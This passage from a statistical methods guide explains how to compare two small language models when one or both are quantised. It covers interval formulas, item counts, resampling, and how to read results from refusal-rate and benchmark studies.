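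| Label replies from both the original and the build by hand | Two people's time, usually the largest cost |
| Compare the sum, average and PMI under cloze scoring | Simple arithmetic, plus one short run to score the options without their questions |
| Rotate the options under lettered scoring | Four runs for each four-option question |
| Report how often a model says "Yes" and how well it separates the two kinds of question | Simple arithmetic |

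Abbas and colleagues ran all their batch tests and multiple-choice scoring, which covered eight models at three precisions, in about a day on a laptop GPU with 6 GB of memory. For LLM.int8(), the batches and padding also have to stay the same.

An evaluator would need human labels for about 200 true refusals from the original model and another 200 from the quantised build to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It is more efficient to have people label every pair of replies that the detector labelled differently, which would be about 146 of the 520 pairs for SmolLM2-1.7B. The evaluator should add a random sample of the other pairs, because the detector can miss a real change by giving both replies the same label. The annotators should not know which reply came from the quantised build.

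The error rates and corrections from Abbas and colleagues do not transfer directly to other builds. They tested only two formats, on models of up to 1.7 billion weights, and did not test GPTQ, AWQ or any llama.cpp format. They also limited the models' replies to 64 tokens, although raising the limit to 256 for two models changed at most three refusal labels in any run.

An evaluator should choose the main scoring rule before seeing the quantised results and report the others alongside it. Otherwise, they could present either a gain of 9.8 points or a loss of 13.6 as the main result for the same build on the same questions.

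## Comparing two small models when one or both are quantised

Which versions of two small models to compare depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to find out which model learned a behaviour in training has to compare the 16-bit originals. A user choosing a model for a particular laptop or phone should compare the builds that will run on it, in the same software. Someone with a fixed amount of memory should compare everything that fits, which may include a large model at 4 bits and a smaller one at 16.

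The answers can differ even within one study. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, gave models 15 tasks, such as cleaning a public-transport timetable, with tools for reading files and running code. Each model attempted each task five times, and automatic checkers marked the files it produced. Two Qwen3.5 models ran in llama.cpp both as originals and as Q4_K_M builds:

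| | 4B model | 9B model | 9B model's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit original | 69.3% | 81.3% | 12.0 points |
| 4-bit build | 77.3% | 80.0% | 2.7 points |

The original 9B model leads the original 4B model by 12 points, but the quantised 9B build leads the quantised 4B build by only 2.7 points, or two attempts out of 75. The 4B build was also faster and more likely to solve a task five times in a row (67% against 60%), so someone choosing between the two builds could reasonably prefer it. Someone with 8 GB for the weights might instead be choosing between the 9B build, at about 6.5 GB, and the original 4B model, at about 8 GB. In that comparison, the 9B build leads by 10.7 points.

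Fifteen tasks are too few to establish any of these leads. The 95% interval runs from 50.7% to 86.7% for the original 4B model and from 62.7% to 93.3% for the 9B build. The 4B build's apparent gain over its original is also compatible with no change.

### Getting the most from a fixed amount of memory

Larger studies also tend to favour a bigger model at about 4 bits over a smaller one at higher precision. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models had the best robust accuracy for a given total number of bits. An 8-bit model stays closer to its original, but a 4-bit model of the same total size has about twice as many weights. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation cut the memory for weights by a factor of 2.7 to 3.6, while accuracy changed much less and sometimes rose. Switching to a smaller model, by contrast,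 could lower the share of programming tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts.

The advantage may depend on the task. *Tetra* (2026) describes a format that uses about 2.7 bits per weight. Models in this format scored higher on MMLU than AWQ builds of the next smaller model that used about the same memory, but there was no clear difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Reasoning models also need memory to store the keys and values of earlier tokens, and this memory grows with the length of the reply. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) includes it in the memory budget. For models smaller than about four billion weights at 8 bits, using extra memory for a larger model usually worked better than using it for longer reasoning. A 4-bit 4B model with 10,000 tokens for reasoning did better than an 8-bit 1.7B model with 18,000.

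### Four versions instead of two

To measure how far quantisation distorts a comparison, a researcher needs the original and quantised versions of both models. The researcher should test all four on the same items and quantise both models with the same tool and settings. Quantisation then changes the gap between the models by one model's shift minus the other's, as in the formula from the first section.

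The results from Abbas and colleagues' corrected keyword search provide an example. They gave the models 520 harmful requests, and these are the shares that two of the models did not refuse:

| | SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original (float16) | 36.9% | 0.2% | 36.7 points |
| 4-bit build (NF4) | 55.4% | 1.0% | 54.4 points |
| Shift | +18.5 points | +0.8 points | **+17.7 points** |

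Quantising both models widens the gap in refusal rates by 17.7 points, almost half its original size. Qwen refuses more often at both precisions, so a comparison of the quantised models would correctly show which one refuses more but would overstate the difference.

Two models with the same format name may not have been quantised in the same way. *Compress and Forget* (2026) used the same 4-bit format and did not set any layers to be excluded from quantisation, but a later inspection of the loaded model showed that the library had left the output layer at full precision. Checking which parts of each build are quantised takes little time.

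The change in the gap also depends on the prompt. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) measured how well a Llama model and a Qwen model, each at 8 and 4 bits, recovered when a tool failed. Llama's 8-bit version had an advantage of 20.2 points under one prompt and at most 4.4 under the other four. For Qwen, the difference ranged from 35 points in favour of 8 bits to 50 points in favour of 4 bits. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have reported either result for Qwen as a general effect of precision. It is safer to repeat all four runs with several wordings of the prompt.

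### How many items a gap needs

The change in a gap is less certain than either of the shifts it comes from. If the two shifts vary independently, then

**standard error of the change in the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),**

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two shifts. If each is 2 points, the result is about 2.8. In the example above, the formula for paired items gives about 2.2 points for SmolLM2 and 0.4 for Qwen, so the change of 17.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 22.

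To plan a study, a researcher needs a guess at how much outcomes will change. For Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts, Kaya's results give a variance of 0.157 per prompt, which is where the standard error of about 2 points with 400 prompts came from. If both models vary that much, a 95% interval of ±*m* needs

**N = 1.96² × 2 × 0.157 / m².**

For *m* = 0.03, or 3 points, this is about 1,340 items. Other aims need more:

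| Aim | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% interval of plus or minus this size | 480 | 1,340 | 3,020 |
| 80% chance of detecting a true change of this size | 990 | 2,740 | 6,160 |
| 80% chance of showing that the change is smaller than this, if it is really zero | 1,150 | 3,200 | 7,200 |

Many refusal tests are much smaller. With 520 prompts, the interval would be about ±4.8 points, so a 3-point distortion would usually go unnoticed.

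#### Resampling whole items

The two shifts may not be independent, because both models answer the same items. If quantisation tends to push both models the same way on the same prompts, the changes cancel in the difference, and the true standard error is smaller than the formula gives. It is larger if quantisation tends to push them in opposite directions. With two standard errors of 2 points, a correlation of 0.2 between the shifts lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.8 to 2.5, and a correlation of −0.2 raises it to 3.1.

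Resampling the items takes care of this without any assumption about the correlation:

1. Put the four outcomes for each item in one row.
2. Draw as many rows as there are items, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate both shifts from the drawn rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for the change in the gap.

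*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) uses the same method to compare how two models respond to a new prompt. It also explains the common mistake of concluding that two models respond differently because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. In one comparison, a measure of agreement with real survey answers rose by 0.014 for a Claude model and by 0.080 for a GPT model. The second rise is almost six times as large, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.172 to +0.045, which includes zero, so the models may have responded equally.

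Related items have to be resampled together. García-Carrasco and colleagues resampled whole tasks, each with all five attempts, and note that intervals are typically about 1.5 times too narrow when the attempts are treated as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps paraphrases of the same question together. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that resamples whole groups and estimates how many items are needed to detect a gap between two models. Detecting a change in that gap will usually take more items because it involves four scores.

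With more than two models, the number of pairs grows quickly, which raises the risk of finding a false difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the paired comparison for two models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends it to any number. In a simulation with four equally good models, testing all six pairs without a correction found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Among six real models with six to seven billion weights, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly on 1,497 questions, but only three still did after a Holm correction. A four-version study of several models has to correct in the same way when it compares pairs of shifts.

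### When the two models start from different rates

A change in percentage points can be misleading if one model starts near 0% or 100%, because its score may have little room to move. In Abbas and colleagues' data, 4-bit quantisation lowered SmolLM2-135M's refusal rate on harmful requests by 4.0 points from 4.8%, and SmolLM2-1.7B's by 18.5 points from 63.1%. The larger model's drop was more than four times as big in points, but the smaller model lost about 83% of its refusals, compared with 29% for the larger one.

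Qwen2.5-1.5B has the opposite problem. Its refusal rate of 99.8% had plenty of room to fall, but a model that refuses nearly everything probably has few prompts on which it almost complies. Suppose that each model complies when a compliance score passes a threshold, that its scores are normally distributed across prompts, and that quantisation raises every score by half a standard deviation. The share of requests not refused would then rise by about 20 points from SmolLM2's 36.9%, but by less than one point from Qwen's 0.2%. The same change in scores could therefore produce shifts close to the measured 18.5 and 0.8 points.

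The order reverses when the change is measured in odds. The odds that SmolLM2 did not refuse roughly doubled, while Qwen's rose about fivefold. Qwen's figure is very uncertain, because it depends on one non-refusal before quantisation and five after. These prompts can't establish which model's refusal is more sensitive to 4-bit rounding, but Qwen's is affected, since it refused fewer *harmless* requests after quantisation.

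Percentage points are still the right unit for estimating how many more harmful requests the builds will answer. For a claim about sensitivity, the evaluator should report the starting rates and add prompts on which both original models give mixed results. The evaluator should choose these prompts using a separate trial run. If they are chosen from the main results, some will have given mixed results only by chance. Their results will shift back in the next run, which would look like an effect of quantisation.

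A precise result can still be wrong because of the scoring rule. On HaluEval, SmolLM2-1.7B gained 9.7 points with quantisation and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 5.4, so the gap between them moved by 15.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. But SmolLM2's gain nearly disappears under a different cloze scoring rule, which would remove more than half of the change in the gap.

### When family, format and size vary together

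*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) tests three models in their original and quantised forms, which looks like a larger version of the same design. All the quantised builds stored weights at about 8 bits. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B used GPTQ and hardly changed. No Qwen score moved by more than 0.6 points, and Llama's largest loss was 2.5 points. The third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, used a llama.cpp file and lost up to 31.6 points. The paper's main conclusion is that the effect of quantisation depends on the architecture and the format.

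The study can't separate the two. GPT-OSS was the only model in the llama.cpp format, the only one with 20 billion weights and the only one without a GPTQ build, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. It was also the only one whose original and quantised build ran in quite different programs. Some of the builds may also have been made from models other than the originals tested. The GPT-OSS build has "ShiningValiant3" in its name, which suggests a fine-tuned version, and the Llama build's name lacks the word "Instruct" found in the original's.

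Comparing GPT-OSS's scores with the rate expected from guessing suggests a simpler explanation:

| Test in Bangla | Original | Build | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 36.9% | 23.3% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 44.0% | 18.8% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA | 58.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| PIQA | 64.1% | 49.7% | 50% |
| BoolQ | 53.9% | 50.9% | 50% |

The quantised build scored about as well as a random guesser on all five tests, so it may not have worked. The original model was already close to guessing on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test of reading comprehension, so quantisation could hardly lower its score. The small loss on that test therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that comprehension survives quantisation.

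Hossain and colleagues suggest testing every model family in every format and at every size. Even two smaller runs would help a lot. Running the unquantised GPT-OSS in llama.cpp would reveal a fault in the software or the prompt format, and running a llama.cpp build of Qwen2.5-7B would show whether the format harms other models too. Neither run would provide evidence about 4-bit builds, which the study did not test.

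García-Carrasco and colleagues faced the same problem when they added five other model families to their benchmark. The families differed in size, tokeniser, template, training data and recommended sampling settings, and one of them, Phi-4, had a much shorter context than the others. They report the scores as describing particular configurations and do not attribute differences in score to model family.

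### When an original does not fit in memory

If a researcher can run both builds but not both originals, the best remedy is to rent a larger GPU briefly and run all four versions on it, using a random subset of the items. The researcher should draw this subset before looking at the builds' results. With the variance assumed above, 300 items would give an interval of about ±6 points for the change in the gap. That is enough to detect a distortion like the 17.7 points in the refusal example, but not one of 3 points.

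An 8-bit build can also replace the original as the reference, and it needs about half the memory. This often works when the build rounds only the weights. In Hua and colleagues' study, such a build changed far fewer bias scores than the 4-bit methods. But an 8-bit build can be worse than a 4-bit one. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, was right 95.3% of the time in bf16, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. If the 8-bit version were the reference, 4-bit quantisation would seem to have raised accuracy by 27 points.

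An 8-bit reference can also be misleading for small models. Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-1.7B's rate of non-refusal fell by 10.2 points with LLM.int8() but rose by 18.5 at 4 bits. Using the 8-bit version in place of the original would therefore put the 4-bit shift at 28.7 points instead of 18.5. An 8-bit reference needs the same functional checks as any other build, and it would be worth comparing it with the original, even on a small subset.

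If neither is possible, the researcher can make several 4-bit builds of each model with different methods and report the full range of scores. If every build of one model scores higher than every build of the other, the result does not depend on a single quantisation method. The average across builds is still not a good estimate of the original model's score, because the builds can err in the same direction. Kaya's five 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by an average of −5.6 points on the jailbreak prompts.

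### What each pattern of results permits

In this table, A and B are the two models. A difference is "clear" if its interval excludes zero, and "equivalent" means a test has ruled out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A's original clearly leads, and the gap between the builds is equivalent to the gap between the originals | A shows more of the behaviour, and these builds give a fair picture of the difference |
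| A clearly leads at both precisions, but the gap clearly changed | A shows more of the behaviour at both precisions, and the size of its lead has to be given separately for each |
| A's original clearly leads, but B's build clearly leads | A learned more of the behaviour, but people who use these builds will see more of it from B |
| The originals are equivalent, but the builds clearly differ | The builds differ because of the conversion, the software or the scoring, and not because of what the models learned |
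| The originals clearly differ, but the builds do not | The models differ. Whether the builds behave alike needs its own equivalence test |
| A's shift is significant and B's is not | Quantisation changed A, but it may have changed B just as much |
| The interval for the change in the gap includes both zero and changes large enough to matter | None about distortion, until the study has more items |
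| A study compares only the builds, made with one recipe | One build behaves differently from the other in this software |
| A study compares only builds, made with several recipes, and A leads every time | A's lead does not depend on one recipe. It probably holds for the originals too if it is large, but this is unconfirmed |
| A study compares a 4-bit build of A with the original of B | One of the two files is the better choice for a user, but the result does not show which model learned more |

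Each row assumes that the builds work and that the runtime was the same throughout. If A's original and its build ran in different runtimes, the first seven rows apply only after the researcher has measured the effect of the runtime.

### Checking someone else's comparison

A reader who has only the published paper can ask these questions:

1. Is the claim about the models, or about particular builds of them? A title that names only the models often belongs to a study of builds.
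2. Did the researchers run both originals on the same items and in the same software as the builds?
3. Do the file names show that each build came from the original it is compared with, and that one recipe produced both builds?
4. Does every build score clearly better than guessing on something?
5. Is there an interval for the change in the gap, or only a separate significance test for each model?
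6. Did the analysis keep repeated attempts and paraphrases together, and correct for the number of models?
7. How close were the originals to 0% or 100%?
8. Does the result hold under a second prompt and a second way of scoring?
9. If the claim is about value for memory, does the budget include the cache as well as the weights?

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* compares five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, all run in Ollama. Two of the files use Q4_0, an older 4-bit format, two use Q4_K_M, and the fifth has no recorded format. The unquantised originals were not tested, and each model gave one reply per prompt with its own default sampling settings. The paper acknowledges that quantisation may have caused some of the models' failures to understand altered prompts. A reader can use its results to choose between those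 five files in Ollama, but a difference between the Gemma and Llama files could come from the models, the formats or the sampling settings.
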